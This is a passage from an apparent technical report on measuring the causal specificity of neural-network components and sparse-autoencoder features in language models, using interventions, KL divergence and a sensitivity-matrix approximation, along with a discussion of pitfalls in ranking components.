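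Calcott's figure of 8.2 bits for the pins has the same weakness. He counts two mappings as different if any of their probabilities differ, so a slight change in where the balls land counts as much as a complete reversal. Blanchard finds a related gap in Woodward's one-to-one notion. When epidemiologists ask how specific an exposure is, they consider how varied its effects are, which a count of effects leaves out. An exposure that causes two similar lung tumours seems more specific than one that causes a lung tumour and a broken hip.

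Analysis of variance has the same limits as the average causal effect, so it isn't a general replacement. It doesn't work for RNA sequences, and it misses the influence of the slot machine's setting, which changes the spread of the payouts but not their mean.

If we describe the effect more coarsely, the measure partly reflects how far apart the heights are. When we measure the plants to the nearest 10 cm, the fertiliser still scores 1 bit and the lamp scores zero. But the right description depends on which differences matter to us. If a grower can sell only plants at least 142 cm tall, a plant needs both the fertiliser and one of the two highest lamp settings. Each cause then provides 0.31 bits of information about whether the grower can sell the plant.

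## Measuring the specificity of parts of a neural network

A language model calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text, the prompt, is to come next. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, neurons transform the information at each token, and both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Activations are the numbers that arise along the way. After the last layer, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

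$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{z_{y'}}}.$$

A program then draws the next token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Researchers can stop this calculation at any activation, overwrite its value and let the remaining layers run on the new one. Overwriting an activation cuts it off from the earlier layers that normally determine it and changes nothing else directly, so it is an intervention in Woodward's sense. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats the calculation as a causal graph that leads from the input to a probability distribution over outputs. Experiments on such a graph are unusually easy because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out, we know the causal model of a network with certainty, down to single parameters, and can read every variable at once. But networks are hard to understand because they have enormous numbers of parameters,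 and hardly any of them have an obvious meaning.

### From genes to activations

No published study seems to have applied the philosophers' measure of causal specificity to a neural network under that name, so the method of applying it below is original to this report. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings), has no section on the measure.

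Interpretability researchers use "specific" and "specificity" in other senses. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) calls a feature causally specific if it has the particular causal role that researchers attribute to it, which a strong statistical association with a concept doesn't guarantee. Mechanistic Validity's *Causal Evidence* uses "specificity" for whether a component's role is limited to the claimed task, which is closer to one-to-one specificity than to fine-grained influence.

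| Role | Making RNA | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | DNA sequence | A component or feature |
| Effect | The RNA produced | The next token |
| Background | Whether polymerase is present | The prompt |
| Intervention distribution | How often we choose each sequence | How often we choose each activation |

A component can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. The term "feature" is less definite: *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use it for neurons, directions in activation space and parts of circuits. The only thing these have in common is that we can intervene on them. Many researchers now get their features from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few items in a large dictionary. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo,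 Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studies dictionaries with up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time. We can change a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation.

We treat the next token as the effect, not the list of probabilities for it. The prompt and the setting together determine the probabilities exactly, and almost any change to an activation alters some of them slightly. If every slightly different list counted as a different effect, nearly every setting would have its own effect, and the score would mostly reflect how many settings we tried. Calcott's score for the pins in his Waddington box had the same weakness.

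We face the same choices about the intervention distribution as we did for genes. We could draw settings from the activations that the component takes in real text, which corresponds to counting actual variation. A feature from a sparse autoencoder would then usually be off. According to Paulo and colleagues, each feature is active in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. If we turned a feature on one time in 10,000, whether it was on could provide at most 0.0015 bits of information about the next token, however large its effect. If we turned it on half the time, the limit would be 1 bit.

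An even spread over all values corresponds to counting possible variation. But activations often have no natural upper limit, so we would have to choose one, and many of the resulting combinations would never occur when the model is in use. Weber's biologically normal interventions suggest the compromise of keeping the activation near its usual values. His requirement that the organism survive has a counterpart in requiring that the model still write fluent text. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) does something similar in one experiment. Another model grades the text at each strength of intervention, and the paper reports results only up to the point where fluency falls below a threshold.

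Many common interventions can't measure specificity on their own because they use only one replacement value. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes replacing an activation with zero, its average or its value from another prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* proposes using the constant that harms the model's performance least. We can get a score by treating "replaced" and "left alone" as two settings, but that score can't exceed 1 bit, even if the component's normal values give much finer control.

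### The score for one prompt

The score compares probability distributions, for which we need the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is another name for the relative entropy that Janzing and colleagues used to measure the strength of an arrow:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r) = \sum_y p(y) \log_2 \frac{p(y)}{r(y)}.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and it is large if p often produces tokens that r makes very unlikely.

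For a given prompt x, suppose that we set component C to value a with probability q(a), which gives the output distribution p(y | x, do(a)). Averaging these distributions gives

$$\bar p_x(y) = \sum_a q(a)\, p(y \mid x, do(a)),$$

and the specificity of C in this prompt is

$$I_x(E; do(C)) = \sum_a q(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, do(a)) \,\|\, \bar p_x\big).$$

This is mutual causal information with the prompt held fixed, and also Ay and Polani's information flow for a single state of the background. Each divergence in the sum is what Schamberg and colleagues call the total effect of one setting.

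Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature is equally likely to be low or high, and that the prompt is "The film was". The model continues with "good" 20% of the time if the feature is low and 80% if it is high, and otherwise with "bad". On average, "good" comes up half the time. The output distribution for each setting diverges from this average by 0.28 bits, so the score is 0.28 bits.

Researchers more often measure how much an intervention changes the model's output. Paulo and colleagues define the strength of an intervention as the average divergence of the altered output from the original output. A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same output every time, which is trivial to interpret, so they compare only interventions of equal strength.

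Strength in this sense can be high when specificity is zero. If every setting of a component makes the model print the same token, each intervention may be very strong, but the choice among them makes no difference. The two quantities differ by exactly the divergence of the average output from the clean one:

$$\sum_a q(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_a \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}) = \sum_a q(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_a \,\|\, \bar p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}).$$

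If the feature in the film example is normally high, the average divergence from the clean output is 0.60 bits. Of these, 0.28 bits are specificity, and the other 0.32 bits measure how far our interventions shift the average output.

The score is easier to calculate than its counterpart for a cell, because the model outputs the probability of every token and we needn't estimate it by drawing tokens. Testing N settings on M prompts takes N × M runs of the model. However, a sample of N equally weighted settings can't score more than log₂ N bits (about 3.32 bits for ten settings), and on average it will score a little too low, because the average output is calculated from the same few settings.

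### Averaging scores and pooling prompts

A component's score will differ from prompt to prompt. If π(x) is the frequency of prompt x, we can calculate each prompt's score separately and average them:

$$I_{\text{average}} = \sum_x \pi(x)\, I_x(E; do(C)).$$

Or we can pool the prompts first. For each setting, we average the output distributions over all prompts, and only then calculate a score:

$$I_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_a q(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sum_x \pi(x)\, p(\cdot \mid x, do(a)) \,\Big\|\, \sum_x \pi(x)\, \bar p_x\Big).$$

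These can give very different answers. Suppose the feature from the film example represents a favourable opinion. Turning it up makes "good" more likely after "The film was", but makes "bad" more likely after "The film was not", because "not bad" is praise. If the two prompts are equally common, the feature's effects cancel when we pool the prompts.

| Prompt | Chance of "good", feature low | Chance of "good", feature high | Score |
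|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was" | 20% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| "The film was not" | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Both, pooled | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The average of the two prompts' scores is still 0.28 bits. The prompt has the same role here as the other switch on the staircase lamp.

Pooling doesn't always lose information. Suppose that the second prompt is "Tomorrow it will be", and the feature makes the model choose "sunny" over "rainy" with the same probabilities as "good" over "bad". The pooled score is then 0.28 bits, the same as the average, because each of the four tokens shows which prompt it came from. If we choose settings without regard to the prompt, the general relation is

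$$I_{\text{average}} = I_{\text{pooled}} + I(do(C); X \mid E).$$

The last term is the information that the prompt X adds about the setting once we know the token. It can't be negative, so the pooled score never exceeds the average. In the first example, we can't infer anything about the feature from the word "good" until we also know which prompt the model was completing.

The average is suited to measuring how finely a component controls the output, regardless of the direction of its effect in each context. The pooled score is suited to someone who wants a feature to favour the same words everywhere and will turn it up without looking at the prompt. The difference is likely to matter in practice, since *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effects of steering a model this way depend heavily on the prompts, layer and strength used.

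### Small interventions

For small changes to an activation, we can approximate the score from the model's derivatives without trying many settings. We derived this approximation ourselves, using standard mathematics at each step.

Let h, a list of d numbers, be the component's usual activation on some prompt, and let p be the usual output distribution. We set the activation to h + δ, where δ is a small random change with a mean of zero. The covariance matrix S of δ has the variance of each number in δ on its diagonal, and its other entries measure how pairs of those numbers vary together.

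1. The change moves the logits by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to h.
2. The softmax function turns this into a change of about FJδ in the probabilities, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.
3. Since δ is zero on average, these changes cancel on average. The average output therefore differs from p only by terms of order δ², which are too small to affect the leading term of the score, so we can measure divergence from p instead.
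4. The divergence of the new output from p is about ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀFJ. We call G the output's sensitivity matrix.
5. The average of δᵀGδ is the trace of GS, that is, the sum of the diagonal entries of that product.

So

$$I_x(E; do(C)) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr}(GS).$$

This is in natural units. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits, which gives about 0.72 tr(GS).

G describes how much the output responds to a change in each direction, and S describes how much we vary the activation in each direction. Only variation in directions to which the output responds adds to the score. If we vary the activation along a single direction v of length 1 with variance s², the score is

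$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2\, v^{\top} G v.$$

Here vᵀGv is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A change that raises every logit equally has zero variance and doesn't affect the output probabilities.

We can check the approximation on a prompt with two equally likely continuations, where moving the feature up by 1 raises the logit of one of them by 1. Then vᵀGv is 0.25. Suppose we move the feature up or down by the same amount, with equal probability.

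| Size of change | Approximate score | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0072 bits | 0.0072 bits |
| 1 | 0.18 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 4 | 2.89 bits | 0.87 bits |

The approximation is very good for small changes but useless for large ones, where it exceeds 1 bit, the maximum for two settings. Sensitivity also depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities already are. If one continuation had a probability of 99.9%, vᵀGv would be about 0.001, and the same small change would get about 1/250 of the score.

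If the changes don't average zero, S still measures their spread around their mean, and the formula still gives the leading term. The average divergence from the clean output is then larger, because it also includes the effect of the mean shift.

The formula also shows why averaging and pooling differ. If we use the same S for every prompt, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the matrices G. The scores can't cancel, because vᵀGv is never negative. Pooling averages the changes in probability before squaring them, so positive and negative changes can cancel.

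### Sensitivity in four language models

Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that indicates whether a text expresses some concept, but pushing the activations in that direction may do little to make the model express it. Shafran and Geva use the same matrix G to study this problem. They define the *capacity* of a direction v as the square root of vᵀGv, so to leading order, a direction's specificity is half the variance of our interventions times its capacity squared.

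They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust. To check that capacity predicts the size of an effect, they pushed activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128, and found that the resulting divergence closely matched the prediction from G. The approximation did badly in the two-word example, but it works here even at a strength of 128, probably because the models hardly respond to most random directions and the approximation only needs the change in the logits to be small, not the step.

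This experiment is good evidence for the part of the approximation that uses G, but it doesn't test the specificity score as a whole. Shafran and Geva measured the divergence of each altered output from the clean one, while specificity uses the divergence from the average of the altered outputs. The two divergences agree to leading order only if the changes average to zero.

Sensitivity was concentrated in few directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva used the eigenvalues λ of G, which give the sensitivity along a set of perpendicular directions, and calculated

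$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this number is k. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or around 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. It was lowest in the early layers (8 to 13) and rose to between 37 and 97 in the later ones. Most ways of varying an activation would therefore provide little information about the next token.

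But even when the count is low, the other directions together may not be negligible. If one eigenvalue were 10 and a hundred others were 0.1, the count would be about 4, although the small ones would make up half of the total. The score for an even spread of interventions would include that half, since it depends on the sum of the eigenvalues.

Directions that represent concepts had more capacity than random ones. They had 90% more when found by subtracting the average activation in ordinary texts from the average in texts that express the concept, and 38% more when found by training a linear classifier to detect the concept. Because the score depends on the square of capacity, a direction with 90% more capacity scores about 3.6 times as high as a random one if we vary both equally.

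High capacity isn't enough to promote a concept. Shafran and Geva write the change in the total probability of the concept's words, to a first approximation, as the product of capacity, *responsiveness* and *alignment*. Responsiveness is low if those words are very unlikely in the current context or already nearly certain. Alignment is high if the direction raises the logits of those words rather than others. They measured all three factors in 16,000 passages of web text, pushed the activations along each concept's direction, and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. The effect was 84% smaller when capacity was low and 95% smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the push could make the concept's words less likely.

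Specificity includes only capacity out of the three factors, because the score doesn't depend on *which* tokens become more likely. A direction can therefore have a large effect on the next token but little effect on the probability of the token we care about. In one of Shafran and Geva's examples, the model reads that box A is blue and box B is green, and then has to complete a sentence about the colour of box A. They pushed the activation towards "green" at each position in turn. Capacity was highest at the last position, but pushing at the word "green" itself, seven positions earlier, had 3.2 times the effect on the probability of answering "green", because the alignment was 0.88 there and only 0.14 at the last position.

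Their results on alignment bear on the choice between averaging and pooling. For each concept, they calculated the direction that would best promote it in each of several contexts. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular. The best direction from one context, when used in another, had less than 10% of the alignment of that context's own best direction in early layers and at most 40% in later ones. This makes it likely that pooling would remove much of the score of many features, though it doesn't show how often a given feature reverses its effect.

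Context also limits which tokens an intervention can produce. As long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that an intervention added went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that 2.5% still includes 3,200 tokens.

Shafran and Geva then used capacity to choose better directions. They averaged G over many texts, kept the 128 directions with the most capacity, and trained classifiers that could use only those. Pushing activations along the directions these classifiers learned, rather than those learned by ordinary classifiers, improved a combined score for fluency and expression of the concept by 17% (Llama) to 118% (Gemma). The restricted classifiers detected the concepts almost as well, with a median accuracy of 90.4% against 93.8%. Ordinary classifiers evidently relied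 partly on directions that predicted the concept but had little influence on the output.

### Earlier measurements

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel had already measured causal information in networks in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020), with one layer as the cause and the next layer as the effect. They used Hoel's effective information, which makes all settings of the cause equally likely. They set every neuron in a layer to an independent random value, sorted the activations into bins, and calculated the mutual information between the two layers. They also used the phrase "intervention distribution", without referring to the philosophers.

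Marrow and colleagues chose random values so that their measure would ignore how often each input occurred in a particular data set. A network's ability to handle new data can't depend on those frequencies.

For a single connection between two neurons, effective information was highest at a moderate weight. For a sigmoid neuron, whose output flattens near 0 and 1, the peak was at a weight of about 2.7. The second neuron hardly responds to the first when the weight is near zero. When the weight is very large, almost every input pushes the second neuron's output to the same extreme, so the output carries little information about the input. A large weight is therefore a poor sign that the first neuron has fine control over the second.

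They also tracked whole layers during training, with three runs each for a network learning to classify irises and another learning to recognise handwritten digits. Effective information changed most when the networks' errors were falling fastest. It was generally flat once a network had begun to overfit, that is, to improve on its training examples but not on new ones. The pattern is suggestive, but the networks were very small, and the timing doesn't show that the change in effective information helped them learn.

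The networks had to be small because the measure is hard to calculate. The digit network had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons, and the group shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels and left out half the digits. Each measurement still took ten million random samples. With eight bins per neuron, a layer of six neurons has 262,144 possible states, and a layer of 30 has about 10²⁷. The score for the next token avoids this problem because a vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens and the model gives their probabilities exactly.

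Later work on effective information approached the difficulty differently. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) treats a network's output as the centre of a bell curve whose width is the network's typical prediction error, so that nearby outputs overlap and the effective information stays finite. This quantity can then be approximated from the network's derivatives. *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information* (2023) also divides the result by the number of inputs, to compare networks of different sizes. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) looks for causal emergence inside networks trained by reinforcement learning, but it divides information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts instead of using interventions, which it leaves to future work.

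The closest match to the formula for specificity comes from research on explaining classifiers. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) measures the information flow from a small set of hidden factors to a classifier's output. The factors belong to a separate model that generates inputs, such as images, and they depend on nothing else, so information flow equals ordinary mutual information. *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (2021) uses the same measure. In both papers, the measure shows which changes to an input control the classifier's output. Applying it to a component of the network requires overwriting the component's activation while keeping the input fixed.

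## Whether the measures can rank components and features

We can rank components by their scores in bits, but the ranking may depend on choices that have nothing to do with the network, as a model with two features illustrates.

One feature is a gate, and the other is a content feature with four values, each with its own token. When the gate is on, the model prints the matching token 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other three content tokens. When the gate is off, the model always prints a fifth token. The gate is on with probability p, which depends on the prompts, and we use the same p when we set the gate ourselves. We set each of the four content values equally often.

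With the gate on, the content feature provides

$$2 - \left(0.9\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2 30\right) \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

It provides nothing when the gate is off, so its score is 1.37p bits. The token always shows whether the gate is on, so the gate's score is the full entropy of p.

| Probability that the gate is on | Content feature | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.34 bits | 0.81 bits |
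| 0.5 | 0.69 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.67 | 0.92 bits | 0.91 bits |
| 0.9 | 1.24 bits | 0.47 bits |

The order reverses near p = 0.67. The model is the one of DNA and polymerase with some noise added, and its ranking depends on the background in the same way.

If p is the gate's frequency in ordinary use, the table shows which feature accounts for more of the variety in what the model prints. Someone who wants to steer the model might care more about which feature offers finer control once the gate is on. That is the content feature at any p, since it provides 1.37 bits and a gate with two states can provide at most 1. But the gate explains why the model printed the fifth token instead of one of the other four, even where its score is lower, because finer control doesn't guarantee explanatory priority.

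The content feature ranks above the gate on one-to-one specificity only when p is above about 0.78, where it has the lower normalised variation. When p is between 0.67 and 0.78, the content feature provides more information than the gate, but the gate is closer to one-to-one.

### Charging for size

In real networks, unlike in this model, some components contain others. Suppose we score an attention head and the whole layer it belongs to, randomising the head and the rest of the layer in the same way each time. The layer scores at least as high as the head, because its score is the head's score plus whatever the rest of the layer adds. A ranking that includes both will therefore favour the largest candidates, which are usually the hardest to understand. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* notes that all the information leaving a layer passes through the residual stream, but that such a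 coarse unit is generally difficult to interpret.

The result depends on treating R the same way both times. Suppose the effect occurs only if A and R are both on, as with the safe that needs two keys. If we hold R on and set A at random, A scores 1 bit, but if we set both at random, the pair scores only 0.81 bits.

We could compare only components of the same size, or divide each score by the entropy of the cause, as Gebharter and Eronen do in one of their ratios. We could also subtract a fixed penalty for each head or neuron, but someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives figures that show how much this can matter. He used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". Its preference for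 the right name is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

Asiaee ran the model on altered prompts that disrupted this preference, restored the original activations of a chosen group of heads, and measured how much of the preference returned. Three heads restored 96.4% of it, and thirteen restored 97.2%. The ten extra heads added 0.8 percentage points, so any penalty above 0.08 points per head would favour the smaller group. These percentages measure recovery of one behaviour, not specificity, but ranking groups of heads by specificity in bits would also require a penalty for size.

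### Backups and interactions

A component with a backup can score zero, like the mains supply when a battery takes over. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* described this problem for neural networks in 2024. In overdetermination, two neurons are both active and either would be enough to push a later neuron close to its maximum, so removing one changes little. In preemption, a backup component has no effect until researchers remove the component that normally produces the effect. Preemption is easier to detect, because researchers can remove the components they have already found and test the rest again. With overdetermination, they don't know which components to remove together.

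By 2024, researchers had found preemption in language models, but according to the paper, no confirmed case of overdetermination in them was known. The paper noted that parallel components usually add to each other's effects, so each can still be found. It recommended that researchers switch components on where they are normally inactive, as well as off where they are active.

The two kinds of test can give very different rankings. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compared them on several tasks, including the one with Mary and John. For the *removal* test, they ran the model on the normal prompt but gave one head its activation from an altered prompt. For the *restoration* test, they ran it on the altered prompt and gave the head its normal activation. Let Y(h, r) be the result when the head has activation h and the rest of the model has input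 r, with 1 for normal and 0 for altered. The effects are

$$\text{removal} = Y(1,1) - Y(0,1), \qquad \text{restoration} = Y(1,0) - Y(0,0).$$

The removal effect minus the restoration effect is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. Two everyday systems show how large this interaction can be if we count the outcome as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't.

| System | Removal of one cause | Restoration of one cause | Interaction |
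|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor that either of two power supplies can light | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Safe that needs two keys | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by each effect and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 Small for a grammar task whose two prompts differed by one word. For the task with Mary and John, it was 0.51 when the altered prompts were less similar to the normal ones, and only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 Medium.

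Neither test is enough by itself. Removal misses the backup heads that take over from the heads that normally supply the name, because the interaction between the two groups is negative. Restoration assigns almost no importance to heads that detect repeated words, because they matter only when other heads are active. In the removal test, replacing the activations of all 144 heads reduced the preference for the right name by 3.68, less than the reduction of about 4.7 from replacing only the 26 heads known to do the task.

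Both tests compare two settings of a head, but they hold the rest of the model at different values. We could report both scores, or score groups of heads together, as *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does. But the number of possible groups grows quickly, with 10,296 pairs among 144 heads and about 8.6 billion among the 131,000 features in a large sparse autoencoder.

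Testing a sample of the pairs may be enough to find many backups. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built an artificial system with a known structure and used the results of some interventions to predict the results of others. When he increased the number of pairs tested from 4 to 56, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. The method reliably found components that could replace each other, but was unreliable at finding components that worked only in combination.

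Some components should rank equally. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network in which A and B each copy the input and the output is on if either copy is on. An explanation that mentions only A reproduces the network's normal behaviour, and so does one that mentions only B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't decide between them, because A and B have identical roles. Turning on either one alone while the input is off turns on the output. Any difference in their ranks would therefore come from an arbitrary feature of the method.

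We may also miss a component because we chose the wrong effect. Researchers had found a feature in the small model Pythia 70M that helps it continue numbered lists. Their diagram showed nothing leading to this feature because they had looked only for causes of the next token. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* used the feature's own activation as the effect and found earlier features that detect single numbers. These feed into features that detect series of numbers, and then into features that detect increasing series.

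### Activations the network never reaches

Overwriting part of an activation can put a network in a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this is hard to avoid in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its natural values fill a disc of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41r from zero. Enough such swaps will also produce points outside almost any other shape, except a box lined up with the axes.

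They also examined three common methods for altering activations. One adds the average difference between two classes of activation, another rebuilds activations with a sparse autoencoder, and the third swaps a learned part of the activation between prompts. They compared altered and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than in the baseline, which compared natural activations with each other.

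This is harmless for many purposes if the change does not affect the later layers. But Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which it would mislead a researcher. The network adds the outputs of three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is positive, and to class B otherwise. The third unit outputs zero for every natural input. If we add the average difference between the classes to a class B activation, the network switches its answer to A, as intended. But for one of the two kinds of class B input, the switch comes entirely from the third unit.

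That unit's specificity depends on which settings we allow. Its only natural value is 0, so it scores 0 bits over its natural range. If we set it to 0 and 0.5 equally often on class B inputs, it determines the answer and scores 1 bit. The higher score is correct for someone who wants to control the network by overwriting activations, but it gives no information about how the network normally distinguishes the classes.

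Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training the swapping method to keep altered activations close to natural ones with the intended properties. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without making the interventions less accurate, as long as the new requirement had a small weight. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the method reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Smaller distances were also associated with better results on classes that the method had not been trained on.

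They acknowledge that staying close to natural activations lowers the risk but may still activate a silent unit. They also have no general way to tell harmful from harmless divergence. A simpler precaution is to copy each component's complete settings from real prompts, but then rarely active features will score close to zero. Even a setting copied from a real prompt can be unnatural in combination with the new prompt's other activations. A ranking should therefore include a measure of how far its interventions moved the network from its usual states.

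### Varied nonsense

A component can score well by making the model print many different irrelevant words, because the formula counts distinguishable outcomes whether or not they are relevant. Suppose a feature has 16 equally likely settings, each of which makes the model print a different irrelevant token. It scores 4 bits, while the feature that changed the chance of "good" from 20% to 80% scored only 0.28 bits.

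If we know what we are looking for, we can solve this by merging the outcomes that don't matter to us. Just as Shafran and Geva track the total probability of a concept's words, we can give the effect only two values, "a word of praise" and "any other token". The nonsense feature then scores zero, provided that none of its 16 tokens is a word of praise. But we have to choose the concept first, so we would miss a feature with a useful function that we hadn't thought of.

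We could also compare the effect we want with the total change in the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests such a ratio by switching off sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-410M, in 303 combinations of feature and context. The ratio is a feature's predicted effect on a chosen objective divided by an estimate of how much the whole output distribution would change. This estimate uses the same sensitivity matrix G as our approximation for small interventions, and its rank correlation with the measured change was 0.997.

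The ratio had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of the change in probability that fell on the selected token, compared with 0.51 for a standard estimate of the size of each feature's effect. The standard estimate was much better at predicting the size of the effect itself, with a correlation of 0.99 against 0.53 for the ratio. The ratio therefore identifies features whose effects are concentrated on the selected token, though those effects may be small.

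Random interventions can also serve as a control. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) calls a set of features specific only if matched random interventions don't produce the same effect. This is a different sense of "specific", but the test would identify a feature that influenced praise no more than a random intervention of the same size.

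### Ranking noise

If we score many components on a few prompts, the top one may rank first only because of estimation error. Suppose 1,000 components all have a true score of 0.10 bits, and our estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. The highest estimate will typically be about 0.165 bits.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines ten features that respond to people's names and compares how selectively each one responds with how much removing it degrades the model's output. The most selective features tended to have the smallest effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This is a reason not to use selectivity as a substitute for causal influence. With only ten features, though, the evidence is weak, because a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

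*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods of the time found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests. *Dead Salmons* looks for similar errors in interpretability by repeating an analysis on networks with random weights. If B random networks produce b results at least as good as the real one, the p-value is

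$$\frac{1 + b}{1 + B}.$$

The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the layers of BERT, an early language model. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. When probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed the test. Much of the information was already in the representations of individual words and remained even after random processing.

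The result for geography was more positive. Probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The later trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training the layers improved the predictions.

These experiments tested what probes could read, not what interventions could change, but the same comparison with random networks would be useful for specificity. Overwriting an activation in a random network also changes the network's output, so its components will have positive scores too. If a trained component scores no higher than its random counterparts, its rank is not evidence of what the network learned, though its score may still accurately measure how much control it gives.

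Asiaee deals with the other source of error, which is having too few prompts or interventions. He treats each result as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions, and calculates an interval that remains valid however often a researcher checks the results. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed in advance, a simpler 95% interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

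on either side of the estimate. We can adapt this to specificity. If we use the same ten equally likely settings on every prompt, each prompt's score lies between 0 and 3.32 bits. To estimate the average to within 0.05 bits, we would need about 8,100 prompts. To be 95% confident that the intervals for 1,000 components are all correct, we would need about 23,400. These are worst-case figures. Asiaee found that intervals that adapt to how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in his experiments.

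His experiments on recognising handwritten digits show why the interval matters. He reduced a network's layer of 512 units in several ways, and checked whether the simplified network gave the same answers as the original when he swapped activations between images. One method kept the units whose activations varied most, and another merged units. With 128 units left, the results depended on how many activations he swapped.

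| Chance of swapping each activation | Keeping the most variable units | Merging units |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.7% agreement | 95.6% agreement |
| 50% | 49.3% agreement | 48.3% agreement |

The order appears to reverse, but the margin of error in the second row is 4.6 percentage points, so those results don't support any ranking. Both simplifications, however, are good under mild interventions and poor under severe ones. The results also depended on how he measured agreement. In another test with half of the activations swapped, counting matching answers gave 67.4%, while a measure based on the output probabilities gave 57.8%, and the intervals didn't overlap.

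### What a ranking must state

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim about a network's internals should specify the quantity it concerns, the interventions it relies on and the explanations that those interventions can't tell apart. They use the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, two components may tie under one kind of intervention and differ under another.

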